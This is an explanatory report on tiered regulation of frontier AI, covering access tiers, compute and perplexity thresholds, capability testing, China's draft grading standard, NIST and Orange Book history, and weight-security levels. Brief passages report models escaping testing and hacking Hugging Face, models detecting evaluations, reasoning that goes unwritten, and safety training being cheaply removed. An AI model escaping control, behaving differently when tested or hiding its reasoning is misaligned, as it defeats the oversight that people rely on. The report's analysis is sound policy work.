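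For misuse, the equivalent of Rmax is the most dangerous thing the model can help with, and the equivalent of Rmin is the trustworthiness of the least trusted customer. The filters that block harmful requests correspond to the Orange Book class. On this view, a company could safely relax the filters for vetted customers, and Anthropic has relaxed them. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models block most cybersecurity work because the same skills can find a flaw to fix it or to exploit it. Security professionals who qualify get its most capable models with less blocking. In return they accept closer monitoring, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Blanco (2026), in *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso*, lists the program's three access tiers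 as Defense, Red Team and Specialized.

Other restrictions in 2026 were temporary. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity*, reported in June that OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers approved by the US administration, which had asked for the limit. OpenAI expected to open it more widely within weeks. Anthropic made Mythos 5 available to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Two weeks earlier, it had taken Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, offline to comply with an order blocking their use by foreign nationals. A classified system would have marked the models NOFORN and kept serving everyone else. Anthropic withdrew them from everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign.

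A staged release lowers Rmin over time, which makes sense if the danger also falls. The danger from software flaws can fall, because defenders who get the model first can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get it. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) credits Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier programme for defenders, with helping to uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, though the software's owners still have to fix them. The argument is much weaker for help with biological weapons, because nobody can fix people's vulnerability to them in a few weeks.

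The kind of access matters as well as who has it. In 1970, Ware's task force had already ranked systems by what users could do with them, from fixed database queries (the safest) to full programming (the riskiest). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) applies a similar scale to outside testers, from "black-box" access with minimal information to "white-box" access with comprehensive information. But it recommends deeper access when a new model makes a large jump in capability. A regulator would therefore want to give testers more access to a dangerous model and the public less.

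### A proposal to tier access

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes making access the main subject of regulation. Tier 1, for learning, covers models with deliberately limited abilities that anyone may download or use anonymously. Tier 2, for research and development, adds registration, identity checks and monitoring as capability rises. Tier 3 covers frontier models. Only vetted organisations may use these, for vetted purposes, through a service that logs their activity and can cut off their access.

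A regulator would rate each system on its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the domain where it works (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest result sets the tier:

T = max{T(C), T(A), T(D), T(S)}

This is the high-water mark again. A model of middling ability could land in Tier 3 because it can act for long periods without supervision, and a developer can't bring it down by declaring that it is for schools. Toh and Jain then set a ceiling on the breadth of access, X, which runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download the model):

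X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

The ceiling B falls or stays the same as capability, autonomy or the stakes of the domain increase, and it rises or stays the same as demonstrated safety increases.

The Defense Department usually started from the data and the users and worked out what machine a site needed, whereas Toh and Jain start from the model and its safeguards and work out who may use it. The 1985 table can also be used in that direction. A B2 machine in an open environment supports an index of at most 2, so if it holds Top Secret data (Rmax = 5), every user needs a rating of at least 3, which is a Secret clearance.

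Toh and Jain's formula can't yet produce an answer like that because they give no values for B. They also have no scale for users, so "vetted" could mean anything from a phone call to a 15-year investigation. Their S combines the risk of the declared use with demonstrated safety, but a riskier use should raise the tier, while better demonstrated safety should widen access, so one number can't represent both. A regulator could easily separate the two, but would have to build the scale of users from scratch.

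### Weak vetting and copies beyond control

The comparison with classified systems is weakest at that scale. Even a Secret clearance typically meant a search of FBI fingerprint and investigative files. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan to run identity checks on "users with high output needs", which would miss a careful attacker who asks only a few questions. The reviewers gave that framework a zero for proof that its containment measures, including access controls, would be sufficient.

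Clearances are also portable. The Defense Department accepted the Energy Department's "Q" clearance as a basis for its own Top Secret clearance, so an official at one agency knew roughly how far to trust another's check. AI has no vetting standard that is shared in this way. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that outsiders are unsure how even the US government's "trusted partner" programme works, which gives chosen companies early access to the most advanced models. And when a developer vets an organisation, it depends on that organisation to vet its employees. The 1985 rule would rate the whole arrangement by the least trustworthy person who has a login or receives unreviewed output.

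Monitoring can make up for some of this, since a developer that runs the model on its own servers can see the requests and revoke an account. But vetting and monitoring only help if the customer can't get the same capability elsewhere. The Stanford security expert Alex Stamos raised this objection to the order against Fable in Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). He had reviewed an analysis of research on the model and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. This suggests that restricting access to a model helps only until a comparable one is freely available. It doesn't show that limits on Mythos were useless, because Stamos was discussing Fable, which Anthropic had pitched as the safer version of Mythos.

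Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download a copy and access can no longer be controlled. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model, for under $200 of computing. In the risk index, publication permanently sets Rmin to 0 and lets users remove the protections that a low Rmin calls for. Toh and Jain accept that weights will leak and that some developers will publish regardless, so they expect tiered access to make the spread of frontier models slower and more expensive, but not to stop it.

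## Setting a tier for an AI model: compute, capability and use

NIST's grading procedure begins with a list of information types. A hospital can make this list for its records system because it knows what the system does and what data is on it, but nobody has a complete list of what a frontier AI model can do. One customer uses the model to draft lesson plans, another to search software for flaws, and some find uses that its developer didn't expect.

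People who write rules for AI therefore grade something easier to observe in place of the harm a model might cause. Lawmakers mostly count the computation used in training. Developers test what the finished model can do. A Chinese standards committee has proposed grading the application that a business builds with the model.

### Counting operations

Training adjusts a model's weights as it works through text, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. For the main stage of training, engineers commonly estimate

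operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the weights and the tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. One with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶. The smaller model would just cross the European threshold, and only the larger would cross the American one.

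The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks but can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of factors such as its test results or number of users. The duties for these models have applied since August 2025.

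California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Anyone who trains such a model has some duties, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have more. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a frontier AI law. The Illinois governor signed the AI Safety Measures Act in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest by the law firm 植德律师事务所.

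The Californian law may change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed the law but wanted a stronger one after its models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The existing law did not cover that hack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and even a well-placed threshold is of little use if the duties it triggers don't cover serious incidents like this one.

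The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. This matters because thieves can copy a half-trained model. In *Risk Tiers*, a report on an expert meeting at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) recommend putting a model in a preliminary tier before training and protecting its weights from the start. They expect compute, data and design to predict ability reasonably well, but less well for specialised biology models and for models that improve by reasoning at length before they answer.

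### Frontier models below the threshold

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many took considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread, the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic seems to have counted roughly what California counts.

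"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and a commenter in the same thread thought the largest models, Mythos and Fable, might well have used more. Exceptions matter because SB 53 grades developers as well as models. Suppose a company trains ten models in a year, one with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and nine with 5 × 10²⁵. The large model makes the company a frontier developer. But the law requires a published report only for each new frontier model, so the company could release the other nine without reports, even if some of them were more capable than a rival's larger model. If the company stopped training models above 10²⁶, its future releases wouldn't need reports either.

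All ten would cross the European threshold. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. This would work only for a time. If the computation needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3). Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any one training run, even with no limit on the pace of its research.

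Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A threshold based on a company's total computing power would cover these uses, but it would set a tier for the whole company without showing which of its models are dangerous.

When a threshold misses a capable model, the regulator also loses information. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy, because companies must disclose how they manage risk and government can check what they report. If the most efficient developers fall below the threshold, the state will learn least about the methods that are making the threshold obsolete.

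### Perplexity as a yardstick

A better measure would register improvements in method as well as in scale. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for tracking how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the main stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token. The measure is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | earlier tokens)

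To compute the score, a tester gives the model N tokens of text it has never seen and records the probability the model assigned to each token that came next. Better predictions give a lower score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.761 on the company's own unpublished code, which means it is about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing between 2.1 equally likely options (e^0.761). An unreleased OpenAI model scores 0.732.

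Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay behind each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to go further. He expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, fitted a line to OpenAI's scores and found them falling by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times faster than before. At that rate, a model at 0.732 would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four, but these dates are very rough because the line rests on a few models over less than a year.

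Kaplan agrees that laboratories should track this score, also called pretraining loss, but he has three objections to using it as a limit. His strongest is that the score leaves out reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives figures from his article, which compares OpenAI's loss with Anthropic's own capability index, which combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
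|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that, in the same data, the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. This objection seems decisive against using perplexity as the only measure.

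Kaplan also thinks developers could easily worsen the score on purpose. For example, they could change how training winds down without making the finished product any worse, and customers don't pay for low loss. But to hide ability on a broad capability test, a company would have to sell a weaker product or lie about the results.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories to train smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach bad behaviour. He reports that misalignment scores in an automated audit fell from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much stronger Fable 5.2, after similar later training. This evidence is thin because it covers four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested. Kaplan acknowledges a contrary risk, that stronger base models may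 do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

Scores from different laboratories are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objected that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. But the laboratories also test on different texts, so a regulator would need a common test set that no developer had trained on.

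Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, and would also test a model's broad capabilities after training, test whether it can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Capability thresholds

Developers already use capability to decide when they need stronger safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains that developers name in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risk without enough protection. The three best-known frameworks for doing this are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies revise them often, so the table gives the date of each version.

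| Developer and version | Main risk domains | One threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; AI research | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy CBRN weapons |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | "High": enough help for a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat |
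| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN weapons; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Fully automating the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

OpenAI has a second level, "Critical", for models that could create new ways to cause severe harm, while "High" is for models that make existing ways easier. It defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That threshold is far higher than the one in FIPS 199, where one plausible death is enough for the top level.

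These frameworks grade each risk domain separately, so a model can reach "High" for cybersecurity and stay below it for biology. Grading separately suits misuse filters, because a biology filter on a model that is no help with biology would only inconvenience customers. But a thief who copies the weights gets every ability at once, so protection against theft should follow the high-water mark, with the most dangerous domain deciding how well a company guards the weights.

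Thresholds of this kind also have a role in California law, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. The state uses a compute threshold to identify the developers, who then grade their models against their own thresholds.

Many of these thresholds are hard to apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. No developer reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Several judged the risk of their own models relative to competitors' models. If every company does this, a model can count as safe because another company has already released an equally dangerous one.

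### From a test result to a tier

In a test that the Frontier Model Forum calls a threat simulation, novices attempt a harmless imitation of the main steps towards a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the model's uplift.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at an uplift of 20 percentage points and recruits 80 novices. Eight of the 40 without the model succeed (20 per cent), compared with 14 of the 40 with it (35 per cent). The uplift is 15 points, so if the company went by its best estimate, it would leave the model in the lower tier.

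But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −4 to 34 points, so the model might be no help at all or might be well over the threshold. If a company's test is whether it can rule out an uplift of 20 points, it would have to move the model up a tier. Anthropic took this approach in May 2025, when it applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule that out.

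Caputo and colleagues recommend building such caution into the tiers as a safety buffer. A borderline model would go into the higher tier, and the buffer would be wider where measurements are less reliable or the possible harm is greater. In the example, a buffer of 20 points would lower the company's working threshold to zero, so it would have to move the model up a tier on almost any sign that it helps novices. Testing more people would be cheaper, since quadrupling the number of novices would halve the width of the interval.

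### Why a failed test proves little

A fair test can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it can't. Caputo and colleagues therefore treat capability tests as lower bounds on what a model can do.

Part of the problem is chance. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 2 per cent of attempts. A tester who tries 20 times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who tries 200 times has a 98 per cent chance of at least one success, but has to recognise it among the failures.

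A model's test score also depends on how hard testers work to draw out its ability with good prompts, tools and surrounding software, a process called elicitation. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives separate low-elicitation and high-elicitation forecasts for tests of software work, hacking and AI research, because the same model can get quite different scores. A company that tests with modest tools may learn little about what a determined customer could do. Outsiders may also find better tools after the release, so a low score can go out of date even if the model stays the same.

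A model's abilities can also be uneven, so it may fail an easy step in a test but complete a harder one that the testers left out. Some models may also behave differently because they detect that they are being tested.

Developers nevertheless rely on tests as if they could set an upper bound. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing a model partly by arguing that its risk is below some ceiling. A hard test can support that argument only while models fail it. Once a model passes, the developer needs a harder test or another kind of evidence. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR is finding abilities relevant to AI research harder to measure as they improve. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy judged capability evaluations "not on track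 for the role they are expected to play".

Tests are still useful. If skilled people try hard to draw out an ability with a varied set of tests and fail, that is real evidence that the model lacks it, especially if the model also fails at the easier steps on the way. A failure on one test that the developer ran in a hurry before a release is much weaker evidence, but a regulator who saw only the score couldn't tell the two apart.

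### Modelling the harm itself

The experts at the AIGI convening wanted tiers to depend on more than a model's capabilities, because a capability does harm only if somebody uses it and the safeguards fail. Caputo and colleagues define tiers by expected harm, which depends on how likely and how severe each kind of harm would be. Their two main reasons for having tiers are that they make companies identify risks and plan responses before a dangerous model exists, and that they let the public see how much risk it is being asked to accept.

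Caputo and colleagues recommend numerical estimates wherever possible, as in nuclear safety and aviation. A serious harm with a 1 per cent chance might be acceptable, while the same harm at 5 per cent might not. They consider cybersecurity the most promising case because attacks are frequent, organisations already report many of them, and weaker systems will probably fall before stronger ones, so analysts can correct their estimates as evidence comes in. There is no such record for engineered pandemics. Where numbers are too uncertain, they would use detailed scenarios, with the full disaster as the top tier and partial versions below it. They would use plain capability thresholds only as a last resort.

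This kind of modelling needs information that developers don't have. A company can measure how much its model helps a novice, but it can't easily find out how many terrorist groups want a biological weapon or what skills they lack. Caputo and colleagues would ask governments to supply that information, and they want the public, not the companies, to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Including likelihood also brings back the circularity that FIPS 199 and MLPS avoid. Caputo and colleagues would let safeguards move a system into a lower tier, which might no longer require those safeguards. A regulator could prevent this by recording both the tier before safeguards and the risk that remains once they are in place. The tier would determine which safeguards the developer needs, and the remaining risk would inform the decision to release.

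### Grading the application: China's draft

On 15 July 2026 China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published a draft that grades the applications people build with AI (Mok 2026, *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*). Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* lists the draft as still in consultation, with a deadline of 13 September 2027. The year may be an error, since 13 September 2026 was exactly 60 days after publication.

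China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*, written by a business consultancy, describes how a developer or operator assigns a system one of five risk levels: low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major. The developer or operator first identifies the types of risk from three factors: the setting (such as health care or finance), the task (such as writing content, supporting decisions or controlling equipment) and how capable and autonomous the system is. It then judges how probable each risk is and how severe the effects would be. If different criteria point to different levels, the strictest applies. An appendix lists risks to computer systems, information, the physical world, people's thinking and ethics.

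Suppose two companies use the same model, one to help students with homework and the other to set drug doses without a doctor's approval. A compute threshold would put both systems in the same tier. If they were rated by use, the tutor might be general, because its mistakes are common but small. The dosing system might pose little risk to information but a major risk to patients, so its overall rating would be major.

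Like MLPS, the draft has five levels, lets the operator grade itself and takes the highest result. Unlike MLPS, it also takes probability into account. An operator can lower its level by adding human oversight, and China Briefing advises companies to design products around a target level. This is welcome if the oversight works, but if the operator can later remove the oversight, it creates the same loophole as the AIGI approach.

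The draft also has much less force than MLPS, because it would be a recommended standard with no equivalent of the police filing. That could change, since the MLPS grading standard is also formally recommended and gets its force from the law behind it. China Briefing expects that regulators could attach filing, assessment or licensing duties to the higher AI levels.

Grading by use works best where the use is narrow and the operator controls it. It works badly for a general assistant, whose setting and task change with every request. If the operator grades the assistant for its ordinary use, the grade will not account for the rare customer who wants help with a weapon. To grade it for the worst request it could fulfil, the operator would first have to find out what the model can do.

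## What each level requires

A level affects a system only when a rule attaches duties to that level. NIST gives federal agencies a list of safeguards for each level, which they may edit. Chinese officials describe the attackers that a system at each level must withstand, then list security measures. The Orange Book set requirements for machines that hardly anyone had built but that computer companies were expected to build.

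### The federal baselines

NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* defines a baseline for each of the three levels, drawn from a larger catalogue of safeguards. A baseline contains controls, such as managing user accounts, and enhancements that make a control stricter. The totals below count both and come from cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map*, an independent tally. The last column shows one control at each level, as listed in myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*.

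| Baseline | Controls and enhancements | Account management |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 149 | The basic control: decide who gets an account and remove it when they leave |
| Moderate | 287 | Adds six enhancements, including automatic logging of account changes and logging out inactive users |
| High | 370 | Adds two more: limits on when and how people may use an account, and monitoring for unusual use |

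Moving from low to moderate adds 138 items, and moving from moderate to high adds 83. An agency that grades a moderate system as low therefore avoids more items than one that grades a high system as moderate. The number of items is only a rough guide to cost, because a written policy and a standby data centre each count as one.

FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for federal use, builds on these lists. Its own baselines have 156, 323 and 410 controls, according to FedRAMP's *Rev. 5 Transition Overview* (2023). In a lighter version for some simple services, 66 controls are tested and the provider only attests to the other 90, which is more than half the list.

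### Tailoring a baseline

An agency can drop a control that doesn't apply, such as a rule about wireless networks where there are none. It can inherit a control, such as the physical security of a data centre that several systems share. It can also substitute a different safeguard. For example, a small office that can't divide sensitive duties among several people might screen its staff more carefully and audit them more often. Some controls have blanks for the agency to fill in, so one system's rules can be stricter than another's at the same level.

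NIST requires agencies to account for every control in the baseline, record why they left any out, and have a responsible official approve the result. They may not remove controls arbitrarily or remove any that the law requires.

Tailoring removes only some of the excess requirements that the high-water mark creates. The federal hospital, rated high only for integrity, can lower a control to the moderate version if that control serves only confidentiality or only availability. NIST lists ten candidates for confidentiality and 39 for availability, so at most 49 of the 370 items can be reduced this way. NIST doesn't sort its controls by objective, because a breach of one objective usually affects the others.

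Agencies may also need to add controls. None of the baselines, even the high one, is designed for an organisation that has disloyal insiders or faces an "advanced persistent threat", a skilled attacker who breaks in and stays. An AI developer guarding valuable weights should expect both, so it would need controls beyond the high baseline's 370 to protect against the most capable thieves.

### The Chinese baseline

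The Chinese baseline standard, *GB/T 22239-2019* (2019), starts from the attacker.

| Level | Attackers the system must withstand | Recovery after damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals with very few resources | Some functions |
| 2 | Small outside groups with few resources | Some functions, after a period |
| 3 | Organised outside groups with considerable resources | Most functions, quickly |
| 4 | Hostile organisations, including states, with ample resources | All functions, quickly |

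Every system must meet the general requirements for its level. Systems that use the technologies added in MLPS 2.0, such as cloud services, must also meet extended requirements. For example, a hospital that keeps its records in the cloud must meet both sets.

The rules for entering the computer room, for example, get stricter at the higher levels. At Levels 1 and 2, the operator can post a guard or install an electronic entry system. At Level 3, the entry system must be electronic, so that it identifies and records everyone who enters. Level 4 adds a second electronic system for the most important areas inside. The rules against theft also get stricter, from fixing equipment in place at Level 1 to having an alarm or staffed video cameras at Level 3.

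In *网络安全等级保护2.0云计算与大数据相关工作介绍*, a presentation from a state software-testing centre, 王 counts 211 general requirements in the 2019 edition, apparently for Level 3, against 290 in the old one. The drafters removed outdated items and added some on newer kinds of attack and on personal information. The cloud extension adds 46 items at Level 3, which 王 divides among the companies involved. A provider of basic cloud infrastructure must meet 40 of them and its customer seven. That division would suit AI too, since a company that builds a product on someone else's model can't protect weights it doesn't hold.

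The Chinese scheme also adjusts requirements to the two grades that determine a system's level. A system with an information grade of 3 and a service grade of 2 is a Level 3 system, but it can meet some requirements at Level 2. This reduces the requirements only slightly, since only power supply and data backup depend on the service grade in 王's list of general requirements.

Some duties require organisational changes as well as new equipment. From Level 2, an operator needs a central facility for managing and auditing its systems, and Level 3 adds security management and centralised control. CICPA, the Chinese accountants' institute, observed that many companies had barely begun to build such a facility, and that tools would not be enough without staff and procedures to run them.

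An operator could install everything on the Level 4 list and still be breached by a state's hackers. Because the standard also specifies the attacker that a Level 4 system must withstand, an assessor at least has grounds to object to a system that would have to pass if the list were the only test. The standard has no requirements for Level 5, which it leaves to special arrangements.

### The Orange Book's empty upper classes

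The Orange Book of 1983 defined class D as minimal protection. In the two C classes, the owner of a file decided who else could read it. From B1 upwards, the machine labelled files by secrecy and enforced mandatory controls, which were rules the owner couldn't override. The higher classes required more rigorous designs, and A1 required that the design be checked mathematically. Lipner lists 76 completed evaluations, including some of new versions of the same product.

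| Class | Name | Evaluations, 1984 to 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Discretionary Security Protection | 1 |
| C2 | Controlled Access Protection | 32 |
| B1 | Labeled Security Protection | 28 |
| B2 | Structured Protection | 6 |
| B3 | Security Domains | 5 |
| A1 | Verified Design | 4 |

The Pentagon's Computer Security Center expected vendors to get their existing products rated C2, then add labels to reach B1, while developing the B2 to A1 systems that the military really wanted. Its staff called B1 "training wheels". They were so confident that mandatory controls would spread everywhere that they tightened B1 late in the drafting. An early draft had exempted B1 machines from the rule against copying secrets into less secret files, but the Center restored the rule so that application developers would face the same restrictions on B1 machines as on higher ones.

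In 1984, evaluators gave a C1 rating to IBM's RACF, an add-on that controlled access to files on mainframes, although a draft two years earlier had named it as a likely C2 product. Lipner found no document giving the reason, but people at the time pointed to the requirement that a new file must not contain data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought meeting this requirement would slow the machine too much. A competing product, ACF2, had the feature and earned C2 at about the same time.

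RACF's problem was plain from the text, but many other problems weren't. C2 required access controls over "named objects" such as files. The drafters had worked together for years and knew what they meant, but other people did the evaluations. Evaluators and vendors argued over questions such as whether a channel between two running programs counted as a named object, and whether an operator in the machine room had to log in like everyone else. Their online forum gathered more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

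The evaluators had the final say, and their demands grew. The Orange Book required little design documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on much more because they couldn't otherwise understand the products. Vendors hired people to write these documents, which the vendors' own engineers didn't use. A former employee of one vendor recalled having to isolate the security software on a computer used only for administration, although no untrusted user or program could reach it.

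By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had completed evaluation at B2 or above. A secure network product had also reached B2. Both operating systems had grown out of earlier government-funded security work, so they are poor evidence that the criteria had led ordinary vendors to reach higher levels.

Lipner's main explanation is that few people wanted to buy products in the higher classes. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security evaluation in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, an operating system for personal computers, but later stopped selling it and gave it to a security consultancy. Commercial customers did not want mandatory controls, and even the military had trouble with them. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with secure email, a system based on the standard mathematical model of secrecy was almost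 unusable. Designers could make such systems workable by exempting certain trusted programs from the rules, but this weakened the guarantee that justified the model.

### "C2 by '92"

The Center then aimed for a lower class, C2. A 1987 policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems. Vendors evaluated their standard operating systems at that class, so agencies soon found it hard to buy a commercial system that hadn't been evaluated.

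Vendors had completed 20 evaluations across all classes by the end of 1990 and completed another 56 over the next eight years, with a peak of 17 in 1994. The later 56 included 24 at B1 and 12 at B2 or above, but many of the B1 evaluations were repeats, and Lipner reports no new projects aimed at the higher classes.

Lipner, who reviewed the Orange Book before its release, finds it hard to see the scheme as anything but a failure if its aim was a rich supply of high-security systems. He judges the lower classes more favorably. Most major vendors sought C2, and its features, including controls that let people decide who may read their files, are common today. He leaves open whether vendors would have added these features anyway, and whether the evaluators' particular interpretations were worth their cost. The spread of these features does not show whether the evaluated products were safer in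 use.

The difference between C2 and the higher classes probably lies mainly in how much a vendor had to change. C2 required features that a company could add to an existing product. For B2 and above, the company often had to redesign the product and then find buyers, and the rating did little to help with either.

### Requirements that serve other ends

The Center evaluated only American vendors' products. Other countries responded with their own schemes, and many vendors had to go through evaluations in both the United States and Europe. The Common Criteria later replaced both sets of rules.

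China's 2007 MLPS rules restricted which security products operators could choose for systems at Level 3 and above. The products had to come from companies that Chinese citizens, Chinese firms or the state had invested in or controlled, and their core technology and key components had to carry Chinese intellectual property rights. Suppliers also had to declare that they had left no deliberate backdoors in the products.

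Foreign suppliers objected, and the US Trade Representative argued in its annual reports to Congress on China's trade commitments that the rules shut foreign products out of a market far larger than national defence. Banks, telecoms companies, power grid operators, schools and hospitals had issued hundreds of invitations to bid that cited MLPS requirements. A hospital's records system can easily reach Level 3, so a restriction that sounds as if it concerns state secrets can limit which companies sell firewalls to hospitals.

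There is a real security argument for such a rule, since a foreign government might force a supplier to build in a backdoor that inspectors may not find. But the ownership condition excludes foreign products however well they perform, and admits weak domestic ones that meet the other conditions. It also gives officials a reason to want more systems at Level 3, because each one enlarges the protected market.

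AI tiers could acquire the same secondary purpose. A regulator might require developers in the top tier to use domestic chips or data centres, and some of those rules would have sound security reasons. A useful check is whether a foreign supplier could satisfy the rule by proving that its product is secure. If no evidence would be enough, the rule at least partly serves a purpose other than security, and the regulator ought to defend it on that basis.

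### Five security levels for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) contains the closest AI counterpart to a table of protection levels. It defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop at each.

| Level | Attackers | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
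| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations, in routine operations | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their highest-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

RAND's scale, like MLPS, starts by naming the attacker, but it separates a state's routine operations from its highest-priority ones, while MLPS puts both in Level 4. RAND's scale also includes insider threats from SL3 upwards. NIST's baselines leave both state and insider threats for agencies to address through tailoring.

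Developers have begun to attach such safeguards to capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 recommends security of about SL2 for a model that gives serious help with weapons of mass destruction, and about SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of the company's AI research teams. It adds that these measures protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones, since a thief can target the company with the weakest security.

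Anthropic's stricter standard, which it first applied in May 2025, covers both theft and misuse. It addresses misuse with filters that screen for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It addresses theft with more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the servers. Because weights are large, the speed limit gives security staff time to notice a theft. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second, but more than nine days at ten megabits per second.

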